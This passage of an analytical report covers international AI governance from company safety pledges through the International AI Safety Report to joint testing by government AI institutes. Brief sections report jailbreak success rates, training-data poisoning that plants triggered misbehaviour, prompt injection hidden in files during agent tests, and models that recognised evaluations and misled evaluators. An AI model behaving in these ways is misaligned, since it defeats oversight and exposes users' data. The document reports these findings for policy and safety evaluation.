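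None of this requires bad faith, because, as in the two-state example, a company that holds back alone does worse than one that races along with its rivals. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has argued that fixed thresholds could put a company at a disadvantage if its competitors go ahead with weaker safeguards. A pledge that depends on what others do is a sensible answer in principle, and could even hold every company back if each could see that the others were keeping to it. At present they can see little of this, and such a pledge also allows the rest to lower their safeguards once one company does.

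### The Hiroshima code and its reports

The G7 instead asked companies to describe what they do. Its leaders published a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley Park summit. The code came out of the Hiroshima process, a series of talks that began under Japan's G7 presidency. It lists eleven actions, from assessing risks before release to labelling AI-generated content. The leaders in Seoul said they would keep helping to put it into practice.

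In February 2025 the OECD opened a reporting framework based on the code. Companies that choose to take part answer the same seven-section questionnaire, which covers subjects such as how they identify risks, secure their models and handle incidents. The OECD publishes their answers. Twenty organisations submitted reports in the first round that spring, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, as well as firms that do not develop frontier models.

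Readers can compare two companies' answers to the same question, which is difficult with safety frameworks that are each organized differently. But the companies write the answers themselves, and the OECD does not audit them. A careful reader may notice an omission but will usually not detect a false statement.

### From promise to law

Safety frameworks have since become a legal matter in the EU and California. The EU's AI Act places legal duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic" (very large-scale) risks, and developers can show that they meet these duties by signing a code of practice. As Stelling and colleagues explain, signatories must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets specified criteria. California's law, SB 53, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that also covers models they use only internally. A company that violates its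 own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, although it is still unclear what would legally count as a violation.

Much of the Seoul text has therefore passed into law in some form, especially the duties to assess risks and to have a written framework. The promise to stop has become law only in a weaker form. Signatories of the EU code agree to proceed only if they find the systemic risks acceptable, but they define what is acceptable. California holds a company to the promise only as far as the company has written it down. A developer could be fined for breaking a firm pledge to halt, but faces little risk of a fine if it wrote only that it "may consider" halting. Unless regulators also judge the content of the frameworks, the law gives companies a reason to make them vaguer.

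People who think voluntary promises help prepare for legislation can point to this history. Companies tried out different kinds of framework before any legislator had to choose one, and regulators now have twelve examples to compare. The White House promises were explicitly meant to last only until regulation on the same subjects took effect. Bengio similarly welcomed the companies' commitments in Seoul and said that regulation would have to accompany them.

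Wang and colleagues set out the opposing worry, that a public promise creates an illusion of action and so reduces the pressure on everyone to act. There is some sign of this in Britain. When Computer Weekly asked the technology ministry whether voluntary commitments were enough and when it would push for mandatory ones, officials replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves".

The EU's experience doesn't fit either view neatly. Its member states gave the AI Act their final approval on 21 May 2024, the day the companies made their promises, so the Seoul commitments neither produced that law nor delayed it. They contributed a type of document that the drafters of the code could require. Legislation has also influenced the companies' frameworks. The Future of Life Institute observed that five large developers published fuller ones as legal deadlines approached in Europe and the United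 States. On this evidence, voluntary promises helped to prepare law, but mainly on procedure. They were much less useful for deciding how much risk is too much, which the EU and California still leave largely to the companies. Governments that wanted to set that limit themselves would first need an agreed account of what the models could do, and they had asked Bengio's group to provide one.

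## The International AI Safety Report: how it is made and what it found

Between May 2024 and February 2026, Bengio's group published an interim report, two full reports and two shorter updates, known together as the International AI Safety Report. Governments asked for these publications, and one government supplies much of the staff, but no government can change the text.

### Who writes it and who has the last word

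The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out the working rules, which date from 1 February 2024, three months after the Bletchley Park summit. The UK government cited the IPCC as an inspiration in its announcement but left out governments' approval of the text.

As Chair, Bengio has "final decision-making authority" over the scope, the choice of writers and the content, down to the wording. Unlike in the IPCC, governments do not nominate writers. Bengio also appoints senior researchers to advise the writers. The advisers for the 2026 edition included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the economist Daron Acemoglu and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University in Beijing.

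Staff at Britain's AI safety institute (now the AI Security Institute) and at Mila, a research institute in Montréal, form the secretariat. They help recruit writers, convene meetings, collect comments and coordinate edits. The UK government (2025) has agreed to keep providing a secretariat until the participating countries agree on a long-term international home for the report. The Crown owns the copyright. Britain thus has a larger role than the report's title suggests, and Bengio has written that the government's agreement to give the scientists "complete independence" was important to him.

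Other governments take part through the Expert Advisory Panel, to which each participating country nominates one member. The EU and the UN also nominate members, and the OECD joined them for the first full report. Only some members are officials. In January 2025 the American member worked at the Department of Commerce, the Chinese member at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Japanese member at Sony. The panel comments on the drafts and has to meet at least twice during the work on each report.

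For the 2026 edition, outside specialists first read early drafts on their own subjects. The writers then sent a full draft to the panel, the senior advisers, and reviewers from civil society and companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Chinese company Zhipu.ai reviewed the first full report, but no Chinese company is on the 2026 list. The writers incorporated comments "where appropriate". The IPCC publishes its review comments and the writers' replies, but the report's rules don't require the secretariat to do the same, so readers may not learn what a company or government wanted changed.

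When panel members disagree, the Chair and the secretariat first look for a text that everyone can accept. If they fail, Bengio decides. The members then see a near-final version, and anyone who still objects can have the objection printed in a footnote or an appendix. A member can therefore put dissent on record but cannot hold up publication. The interim report has a page headed "Differing views". The contents pages of the two full reports list nothing similar, although the contributors to both say that they still disagree on some points. (Britain wrote these rules for the interim and first full reports and intended to review them before any others.)

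The International AI Safety Report is barred from making policy recommendations, so it can describe what a safeguard does and how often it fails, but it does not advise governments to require it. Since October 2025, each edition has also carried a notice that the panel "provided technical feedback only" and does not endorse any particular policy.

Under these rules, the interim report took only about six months. The same rules that allow this speed also let a government nominate a panel member, praise the finished report and still dispute any finding in it.

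### What the editions found

| Edition | Experts involved | Who nominated the advisory panel |
|---|---|---|
| Interim report, May 2024 | 75 | 30 countries, EU, UN |
| First full report, January 2025 | 96 | 30 countries, EU, UN, OECD |
| Key Updates, October and November 2025 | A smaller writing team | 30 countries, EU, UN, OECD |
| Second full report, February 2026 | More than 100 | 29 countries, EU, UN, OECD |

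The first edition largely described what experts disagreed about. *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (Bengio, 2024) called research on general-purpose AI "not yet settled science". Five years earlier, the best language models could rarely write a coherent paragraph. By 2024, some could hold long conversations and write short computer programs. Some experts thought a slowdown was by far the most likely next step, while others thought extremely rapid progress was possible or even likely. They also disagreed about the dangers, often because they had different expectations of what society would do to limit them. Every technical method for reducing risk had limitations.

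The first full report, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), had the widest scope of the series. It covered misuse, malfunctions, loss of control, bias, privacy, copyright, the environment, market concentration and the gap in AI research between countries. It paid more attention than the interim report to AI agents, which are systems that plan and act towards a goal with little human oversight.

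The writers stopped work on 5 December 2024. Before the report was published in late January, OpenAI announced test results for a new model, o3, that were far better than any earlier model's on some of the hardest tests of programming and scientific reasoning. On one test of abstract reasoning, o3 reached a level that Bengio and many other experts had until recently thought was out of reach. He added a Chair's note asking readers to bear in mind that AI had become more capable since the writers assessed the risks.

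By October 2025 Bengio had concluded that a single yearly report could not keep up with AI progress. The First Key Update to *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) deals with capabilities. Several models had solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of more than 2,500 very difficult questions written by experts, the best score had risen from under 5% for models of early 2024 to about 26%. In one set of software and reasoning tasks, the best systems had gone in a year from a 50% success rate on tasks that take a person 18 minutes to the same rate on tasks that take over two hours.

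Systems did much worse in tests that resembled ordinary work. The best agents completed 30% of 175 tasks in a simulated software company, and the best model completed 12% of open-ended web tasks such as planning a trip. Studies of programmers had mixed results. In large workplace experiments, developers with AI tools completed 26% more tasks, but in another study, 16 experienced developers took 19% longer with AI when they worked on large codebases they knew well.

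The Second Key Update (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), published in November, is about safeguards. Developers' own figures showed that attackers given ten attempts could still get past a model's safeguards about half the time, although the success rate had been falling. As few as 250 malicious documents in a model's training data could teach it to misbehave in response to a particular prompt. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, were less than a year behind the best closed ones. Researchers had tried to make such models "unlearn" dangerous knowledge, but training on fewer than 100 examples could undo this.

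Because of these weaknesses, developers use several safeguards at once. If two filters each miss one attack in ten, and their failures are unrelated, only one attack in a hundred gets past both. But a trick that fools one filter may well fool the next, so the protection is probably weaker than that.

The second full report, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), appeared on 3 February 2026. It reported that at least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week. In some countries more than half the population used AI, but in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America the share was probably below 10%. There was no sign yet of an effect on total employment, although demand for early-career workers seemed to be falling in some exposed occupations, such as writing. Systems were improving in areas relevant to loss of control but did not yet have the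 abilities needed to escape human control permanently. For the period to 2030, the report used four OECD scenarios, ranging from stagnation to faster progress than before.

Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI agents could "reliably" complete some programming tasks that would take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year before. The press release from the Chair's office announcing the report, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, mentions tasks that take "multiple hours". Both can be true, because agents can complete much longer tasks if they only have to succeed half the time than if they have to succeed nearly every time. An official deciding whether agents can do a job unsupervised needs the half-hour figure.

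### One finding through every edition: biological weapons

The interim report placed biological weapons under the heading "dual use science", meaning research that can help or harm. Bengio wrote that AI-enabled biological attacks "could emerge" as capabilities advanced, but researchers debated how likely this was.

The January 2025 report had a section on biological and chemical attacks, but o3 arrived too late for the writers to assess it. Bengio wrote in the Chair's note that earlier advances in scientific ability had produced more evidence of such risks, and that nobody yet had the information to confirm or rule out major new dangers from o3.

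Some of that information became available during the year. In one study, researchers asked AI models and specialists to troubleshoot virology experiments. The model o3 did better than 94% of the experts, on questions that drew partly on knowledge virologists consider rare. Bengio and colleagues reported this result in October 2025 but warned that many studies in the field had not been peer-reviewed or independently replicated.

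By then, OpenAI and Anthropic had each released a model with extra safeguards because they could not rule out through testing that it would help a novice build a biological weapon. Google DeepMind had done the same after its Gemini 2.5 Deep Think model triggered an early warning under the company's safety framework. The November update found that skilled attackers could often get round such safeguards, and that the safeguards do little for a model that people can download and alter.

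In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that AI systems matched or exceeded experts on many tests of knowledge relevant to biological weapons, but they still could not say how much this raised the risk of an attack. Making a weapon also requires obtaining equipment and controlled materials and carrying out difficult procedures by hand, and some experts think these obstacles remain large for a novice.

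An "uplift study" would answer the question more directly by comparing how well one group performs the task with a model and another with only the internet. But researchers cannot ask volunteers to make a pathogen, and even publishing results about weapons could break national security law or the Biological Weapons Convention. They usually test harmless substitute tasks, such as growing low-risk bacteria. Governments may know more, but much of the relevant data is classified.

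In less than two years, the evidence had moved from debate about a possibility to measurements of expertise and changes in three companies' behaviour. The remaining gap, between good advice and a working weapon, is the hardest to study.

Tests have become harder to trust. By October 2025, a small number of laboratory studies had found models that recognised when they were being evaluated and gave answers that misled the evaluators. By February 2026 this had become more common. Bengio told Transformer, for its article *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), that several concerns had been only theoretical until that year. This matters for biological risk because a developer can drop its extra safeguards only if it can show that a model is not dangerous, and a reassuring test result is weaker evidence if the model may have recognised the test.

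### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues call the general problem the "evidence dilemma". AI capabilities change quickly, while evidence about their effects takes time to collect and assess. A government that acts early may introduce useless or harmful rules that are hard to remove, but if it waits for conclusive evidence, people may be unprotected when the harm arrives. The Xinhua article *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) reports that the UN Panel, which Bengio co-chairs, described the same problem in July.

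How likely a danger must be to justify a rule depends on how much harm the rule does and how much it prevents. Suppose a rule does 1 unit of harm whether or not the danger is real, and prevents 20 units if it is. The rule is worth having if the probability of the danger is above 5%. A government that demands proof is waiting for a probability close to 100%, far above the level at which it should have acted. But if the rule does 15 units of harm, perhaps because it blocks useful medical research, the probability has to exceed 75%, and waiting for better evidence looks much more sensible.

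A scientific assessment can help estimate the probability of a disaster and some of the costs, but it cannot determine how much a society should give up to avoid one. Two governments could therefore accept every finding in the Safety Report and still choose opposite policies. This is a good reason for the report to leave out recommendations, but it also limits what agreement on the science can achieve.

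Waiting for evidence is useful only if it arrives before the harm does. This is plausible for cyberattacks, because investigators see many incidents and can learn from each one. For an engineered pandemic, the first clear evidence might be the pandemic itself. One way to handle this is to add safeguards without waiting for proof, as the developers did in 2025 because they could not rule the danger out.

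Another way is to agree beforehand which evidence will lead to which action. In a foreword to the 2026 edition, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, mentioned capability thresholds and "if-then" commitments as practical approaches. The companies' safety frameworks are built on such commitments, in which a company agrees to add a particular safeguard if a test shows that a model has a particular ability. These commitments shorten the delay between evidence and action, but they depend on tests that can detect the ability.

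### Which governments backed it

In a May 2024 press release, the British government described the interim report as research "supported by over 30 nations". That overstated their support, because thirty countries had nominated panel members and, according to its disclaimer, the report does not represent the views of any of them. Backing the report means nominating an expert and allowing the country's name to appear. Ministers from Britain and the country hosting the next summit also write forewords, so South Korea, France and India have each contributed one.

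The United States and China had both given this modest form of support, nominating panel members for the interim report and the first full one. On 4 July 2025 the UK government's list of panel members still included an American, Abby Warren, a lawyer at the Department of Commerce. The two Key Updates that autumn again counted 30 countries.

The February 2026 edition has the backing of 29 countries, a figure also given in the summary by Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026). The United States dropped out, while China remained. Bengio confirmed that American officials had commented on earlier versions but declined to put their country's name to the final one. The Department of Commerce did not respond to questions about the decision, so it is unclear whether the officials objected to something in the text. The decision may instead have been part of a wider withdrawal from international cooperation,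 as the United States had left the World Health Organization and the Paris climate agreement in January.

The American decision had little effect on the report's contents, since researchers from American universities such as MIT, Stanford and Princeton contributed, as did reviewers from the largest American developers. The decision mattered more for the aim of a shared assessment, because the United States has authority over more frontier developers than any other country. Bengio thought that the wider the consensus, the better.

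### Criticism of the report

*AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) responds to the first full report from the perspective of system safety, a field that studies accidents in complex systems such as aircraft and power stations. It credits the report's writers with identifying fundamental problems in current approaches but objects that they concentrated on technical ways of reducing risk. It also argues that a component is reliable if it does what its designers intended, but that safety also depends on the people and organisations around it. For example, a model that perfectly follows a criminal's instructions is reliable but dangerous.

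The criticism fits the January 2025 edition, whose chapter on managing risk was called "Technical approaches to risk management". The 2026 edition dropped "technical" from the chapter's title and added a section on society's resilience, covering measures such as strengthening critical infrastructure. It also discusses institutional problems, including developers' incentives to withhold information and prioritize speed. These changes answer much of the criticism, but they are clearer in the chapter on managing risk than in the evidence, much of which still comes from tests of models in isolation.

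In another respect the scope has narrowed. The 2026 edition leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and the environment to concentrate on "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities. This revives the complaint, made by unions and rights groups before Bletchley Park, that present harms are being neglected. Bengio replies that careful analysis is most valuable where uncertainty is greatest, and that other bodies, including the UN Panel, deal with the wider effects. This division of labour is sensible if officials also read those bodies' work. Officials who read only the Safety Report will now learn less about discrimination than they would have from the 2025 edition.

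The sources are a more serious weakness. The rules allow the writers to use work that has not been peer reviewed, because the field moves too fast to wait for it, and much of the best information comes from the companies under study. The report relies on OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind for accounts of their own decisions on biological safeguards. In November 2025 one developer reported that an attacker had used its models to automate 80–90% of the work in a computer intrusion, and outsiders had little way to check the figure. A company may play down a danger to avoid regulation, or exaggerate its model's abilities to impress customers and investors, so readers do not know which way to correct for bias.

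The writers deal with their reliance on company evidence mainly by disclosing it. They put an asterisk beside each source that an AI company published, and beside each preprint if at least half its authors work for one. In the passages on biological weapons, most of the evidence about safeguards has an asterisk but the virology study does not, which is a reason to give the study more weight. The asterisks don't improve the evidence, but leaving out company data would have meant leaving out most of what outsiders know about how people misuse the companies' models.

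Every edition also goes out of date quickly. The 2026 report uses evidence published before December 2025, so its newest evidence was two months old when it appeared. The report found no reported case of a general-purpose AI system carrying out a real cyberattack from beginning to end, and it described people working with AI as the usual pattern.

By July, concern about cyberattacks had led the US government to intervene. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the government asked OpenAI to limit the first release of its GPT-5.6 model to trusted partners while officials assessed what it could do. The government had earlier told Anthropic to restrict access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models because of their cyber capabilities. The February finding may still have been right when Bengio's group published it, but an official who relied on it in July would have been reading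 about models that were no longer at the frontier.

Bengio's group has tried to keep the report current with the Chair's note of January 2025, the Key Updates, and the forecasts and scenarios in the 2026 edition. These help, and some findings stay current longer than others. Benchmark scores may be out of date within a few months. The findings that biological risk is hard to measure, that safeguards on downloadable models are weak, and that test results don't match performance at work have changed much more slowly, and they are at least as useful to someone drafting a rule. But to judge a model that is about to be released, a government needs people who can test it.

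## The network of government testing institutes and its joint tests

Britain and the United States created their AI safety institutes to do this testing, and other countries soon followed, according to TIME. An institute's staff might ask a model questions about virology, have it try to break into a practice computer, or write prompts to get around its safeguards. They also research how to make such tests more reliable. Most institutes are not regulators, but the EU's AI Office, which does similar work, also supervises developers under the AI Act.

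### What the institutes are allowed to see

If a developer has published a model's weights, an institute can download the model, run it and study its internal workings. For a closed model, it needs the developer's permission, which may cover only sending prompts and reading the answers. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) points out that this access is too limited for many rigorous tests. The paper uses a standard for outside evaluators that sets open-ended querying as the minimum and access to a model's internals as the ideal. Evaluators also need enough time and computing power, and the freedom to choose their methods.

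In August 2024 the U.S. AI Safety Institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. The institute said it would receive major new models from each company before and after their public release. Nextgov/FCW's *OpenAI, Anthropic to collab with NIST on AI safety testing* (2024) reports that NIST, the standards agency that houses the institute, would not publish the terms because of "commercial sensitivities". Outsiders therefore can't check how long the testers get with a model, or what happens if a company says no.

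The institute's successor, CAISI, has since extended its testing to Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Digital Watch's *CAISI expands frontier AI testing with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI* reports that CAISI has completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often supply a version with weaker safeguards or none. Testers can then see what the model could do for someone who got past its safeguards, which they could learn little about if it refused.

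Britain and the United States have also run joint tests. Under a memorandum signed in April 2024, they share information about models' capabilities and risks, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce. CIO Dive noted that the agreement is non-binding. Later that year, the two countries' institutes tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. Longterm Wiki's *November 2024 joint evaluation of Claude 3.5 Sonnet* lists biology, hacking, and software and AI development among the subjects tested.

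Two states examined an unreleased commercial model and compared their findings, which was close to what governments had planned at Bletchley Park. But they did so because Anthropic agreed, and the company still decided whether to release the model. The later American agreements also provide for "voluntary product improvements", so developers can choose whether to fix problems that the tests find.

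### How the Network began

The US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, announced the Network at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Italy and Germany had signed the founding document and were potential members, but in September the American government named Kenya as the final member for the time being, according to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024). The ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Italy and Germany are represented only through the EU. Silicon UK's *US To Host International Network of AI Safety Institutes In November* noted China's absence.

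The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with the United States as its first chair. In its mission statement (2024), the Network described its members as technical organisations that wanted to begin "a new phase of international cooperation on AI safety". NIST listed three priorities: the risks of AI-generated content, the testing of general-purpose models, and methods of assessing the risks of advanced AI. The launch also brought a joint statement on risk assessment and more than $11 million for research on AI-generated content, according to a fact sheet from the U.S. Department of Commerce.

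For each joint test, a few institutes take the lead and the others contribute translations, test questions or analysis. The Network has published three.

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Published** | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
| **Models** | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 | Four main models, unnamed |
| **Subject** | Mathematics, reading, and questions in 14 languages | Safeguards in ten languages; hacking | AI agents: fraud and data leaks in nine languages; hacking |
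| **Led by** | Singapore, UK, US | Japan, Singapore, UK | Singapore, UK |

In the three joint tests, the institutes wanted to find out whether they could test a model in the same way, and at first they could not. The tests were not meant to decide whether a model was safe.

### One model, three scores

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Llama 3.1 405B, a large model that Meta had published for anyone to download. They deliberately used well-known tests that were already too easy for the best models. *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, describes the exercise.

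On a set of school mathematics problems, Singapore's institute scored 89.9%, more than five points below another institute's result. The British, American and Singaporean institutes had all shown the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, and the Americans and Singaporeans had used the same eight. The teams exchanged code, read through the model's answers together, and traced the gap to their limits on answer length and the way their software picked out the final number. If the limit is too short, the model may be cut off before it finishes, and a script written for one number format can miss a correct answer in another. After the teams fixed this, Singapore scored 96.2%, Britain 94.8% and the United States 96.4%.

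The second difference was intentional. On a reading test that includes questions with no answer in the text, the institutes wrote their own prompts.

| Institute | Instructions to the model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| UK | Basic, no examples | 73.3 |
| Singapore | Basic, four examples | 77.5 |
| US | Detailed, with step-by-step reasoning | 82.7 |

The score, called F1, combines precision (the share of the model's output that is correct) with recall (the share of the correct answer that the model gives). F1 is 2PR/(P + R), where P is precision and R is recall, so a model needs both high precision and high recall to score well.

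None of these results is a mistake. The American team spent extra time finding instructions that suited this test, so its figure is closer to the best the model can do, while the British figure is closer to what a casual user would get. But suppose governments had agreed that any model scoring 80 on a test of some dangerous skill must have extra safeguards. With results like these, the American institute would have asked for the safeguards and the other two would not. Governments that agree on a capability threshold therefore also need to agree on how much effort testers should put into getting the best performance from a model.

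The higher figure is usually the better guide to dangerous skills, because an attacker can also work on improving the prompts. An office choosing a model to summarise documents would learn more from the lower figure.

### Ten languages and an unreliable grader

In the second exercise, the institutes tested whether a model's safeguards hold in languages other than English. They translated more than 6,000 prompts about privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, and "jailbreaks", which are attempts to trick a model into ignoring its rules. Singapore ran the prompts on Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2. A third model graded the responses, and people who knew each language then regraded them.

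In *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), human graders found on average 85.1% of one model's responses acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Most languages did slightly worse than English, and all were within about 10 to 15% of it. Jailbreaks were the weakest area, and in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili at least one of the models handled only about half of them acceptably. On privacy, however, English scored up to 14 points below the best other language.

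The automated grader disagreed with people on more than 5% of responses in six of the ten languages, including 18.9% in Japanese and 15.0% in Telugu. These errors are as large as the differences between languages that the institutes were trying to measure, so it was sensible to base the published results on human judgement. The grader's most common error was accepting a response because it included a warning. For example, when asked about running a DNA test on a named man's lock of hair, one model recommended legal advice but also gave practical tips. The grader accepted this answer, while the human reviewer rejected it.

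Human reviewers also ran into problems. Canada's reviewers, who assessed the Cantonese answers under Canadian law, found that a prompt about copying T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* no longer tested anything, because his copyright had expired there. Better translation won't fix this kind of problem, because a request that is illegal in one country can be legal in another.

A separate part of the exercise dealt with hacking. Britain ran Mistral Large on two sets of tests, one of them developed by France, while Japan and South Korea translated material to see whether language affected the results. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) reports that the teams agreed on their prompts and software beforehand this time, which saved them much of the checking they had needed in November.

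### Testing agents

The third exercise was harder because the institutes tested AI agents. The Network published the results at its Vancouver meeting in July 2025. Nine institutes took part, none of them from the United States.

Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. The institutes adapted 156 tasks, translated them into eight languages and built simulated tools, so that an agent could "send" money or email without doing harm. Some tasks were openly criminal. In others, the user's request was innocent, but a file or website contained a hidden instruction to steal data. A third group was harmless but easy to get wrong, such as posting messages from a file that also contained a password.

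*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports an average pass rate of about 46% for one model and 23% for the other. These rates are far below those in the second exercise, but the models and tasks were different. A pass also required some competence. An agent failed if it could not use the tools to complete a harmless task, which happened in about 30% of harmless tasks in English.

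Incompetence could also make an agent look safe. The Canadian team found that both models resisted hidden instructions better in Farsi than in English, apparently because they were worse at following any instructions in Farsi. A government that saw only the pass rate would mistake this weakness for a working safeguard. The team expected agents to become less safe in Farsi as their Farsi improved.

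Automated graders did worse than in the second exercise. One disagreed with people on 15 to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23 to 41%. Disagreement was highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Some cases were hard for people to judge too, such as whether an agent may send a patient's personal data to a doctor without removing the name. There were also a few signs that the agents had detected that they were being tested. One made up personal details for an official application while advising the user to use "such simulations responsibly".

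Britain led the hacking strand, and its institute ran the tests with Australia's institute and the EU's AI Office (European Commission, *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise*, 2025). They gave two open models 119 puzzles from two collections, with ten attempts at each, and changed one setting at a time. Most changes made little difference. Doubling the amount of text a model could process on each attempt helped it solve almost no more puzzles. Raising the setting that makes answers more random cut one model's average score on the easier collection by about 39% but hardly affected the other model. The choice of puzzles mattered most. The stronger model succeeded in about 68% of attempts on one collection and 11% on the other, so a single score for "hacking ability" would have depended more on the puzzles than on the model.

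The testers also found faults in the tests. In one puzzle, the instructions named a file that did not exist, and four of the ten attempts failed as a result. A keyword search found signs of technical faults in 40% of one model's failed attempts and 13% of the other's. A more capable model would probably have worked around many of these faults, but they are especially serious in a safety test because they make a model look less capable than it is.

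### New names and narrower aims

Between February and December 2025 the two leading institutes and the Network all dropped "safety" from their names.

Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February. It kept its work on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and added a team on criminal misuse. Ministers said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Its testing had already been mostly about severe risks, so the change was largely in emphasis.

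The American institute was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June, but the larger change was to its mandate. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented this as a break with regulation. CAISI was to be industry's main point of contact in the government, assess foreign AI systems, and resist foreign rules that it considered burdensome for American companies. It also continued to test unreleased models for national security risks.

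The Network also changed its name in December, after a meeting in San Diego that CAISI hosted. It is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain coordinates it. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to members' long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* emphasizes the removal of "safety" in its headline.

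The network's new name does reflect a narrower purpose. It was founded with three priorities, AI-generated content, risk assessment and testing, and now focuses on the science of testing. In 2024 its members spoke of advancing safety, but they now speak of helping businesses and governments adopt AI with confidence. An institute can use the same methods for either purpose, but testing whether a model answers customers well does not show whether it can help to make a weapon.

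### What the Network did in 2026

In February the members published what they had agreed in San Diego. The UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight points, including that testers should state beforehand what they want to find out, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat them, and report how uncertain their results are. Most scientists would consider this elementary, but the institutes had differed on such basics in their first joint test.

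The most awkward of the five questions that remained open is how much to publish, since a detailed account of a test for dangerous abilities may help someone misuse those abilities. Canada's institute later proposed being open about a test's purpose and method, with exceptions for sensitive material such as data on biological weapons and hacking.

The Network met again in Seoul in the summer and completed its first guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The guide partly addresses the problem of the three scores. It advises testers who compare models to always use the same grading criteria and the same grader. Whether they should also use the same prompts depends on what they want to know. To find the most a model can do, they may need to adapt the prompts to each model, and they should record every change and its effect. They should also check automated graders against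 human judgement on a sample of answers.

This would have prevented much of the confusion of 2024, although it does not specify how much effort is enough to find a model's limits. The guide also covers only ready-made tests that software can grade. It leaves out the methods that governments most need for the dangers discussed at Bletchley Park and Seoul: attempts to break safeguards, studies of how much a model helps a person with a task, and tests of what a model tends to do when nobody has told it to misbehave. Agents are also outside its main scope, but the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says that members will turn to them next.

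Adan and colleagues, writing in November 2026, found no joint exercise by the Network after the third. Some members have continued testing in pairs. The Singapore AI Safety Institute and Korea AI Safety Institute (2026) tested whether agents leak sensitive data during ordinary use, a problem they had noticed in the third exercise.

### How far technical cooperation can go

One argument for the Network is that engineers can keep working together when their governments quarrel, and its record somewhat supports this. The United States withdrew its backing from the Safety Report but stayed in the Network and hosted one of its meetings. It skipped the third exercise, but the other institutes used CAISI's version of one set of hacking puzzles, and the 2026 guide builds on a draft from NIST.

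The Network survived partly by dropping subjects on which its members might disagree. Neither the US nor the EU has much reason to object to better error estimates. NIST (2026) said that CAISI would "advocate for U.S. interests" in the Network as well as for sound measurement. This cooperation is weaker than the founders described, but it is probably more useful than if the Network had split up over its name.

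The members are also far from equal. Adan and colleagues found that the lead institutes ran the models in the three exercises and built the tools for scoring them. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks for the third exercise and translated and graded others, but there is no record of it running a model in any of the three. It has a permanent team and a multi-year mandate, but no documented computing resources of its own. The lead institutes' scoring tools were least reliable in languages that included Kiswahili, which Kenya's staff were best placed to check.

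Money does not explain all of this, since Canada has no documented model runs either, and the records do not show whether it wanted any. Letting one institute run everything also makes good technical sense, because it removes the differences that spoiled the first comparison. But the other institutes then do not learn to run the tests themselves. Adan and colleagues want every participant to have direct access to the models and to lead at least one part of the work.

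China's absence is a more serious limit. The first two exercises included models from American and French companies but none from China, and Singapore and Australia ran the tests in Mandarin. If the United States and China ever agreed on a capability threshold, their testers would need to get the same score from the same model. Three friendly institutes needed weeks of shared code and joint debugging to do this with school mathematics. Chinese testers can read the Network's guide, but they have had no such practice with the others. (Checking whether a state keeps such an agreement is a further problem, which a later section takes up.)

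A test result does not oblige anyone to act, even if every member of the network accepts it. When American officials wanted OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 in the summer of 2026, they asked the company directly. Kenya's institute would have had little hope of success with the same request, whatever its tests had found.

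## Paris 2025 and New Delhi 2026: the summits turn from safety to adoption

While the institutes were learning to test models together, the leaders who had called for that work were turning to other subjects. France hosted the AI Action Summit on 10 and 11 February 2025. According to CSIS's *France’s AI Action Summit*, "action" mainly meant getting people and companies to use AI. A year later, governments at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi endorsed a declaration that does not contain the words "safety" or "risk".

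### How France recast the summit

More than 1,000 people from over 100 countries came to Paris, compared with about 150 at Bletchley Park. The main themes were investment, culture, the environment, and access to AI for poorer countries. Macron presented AI as a source of progress and France as Europe's leader in it. His government announced more than €109 billion in promised investment over the following few years.

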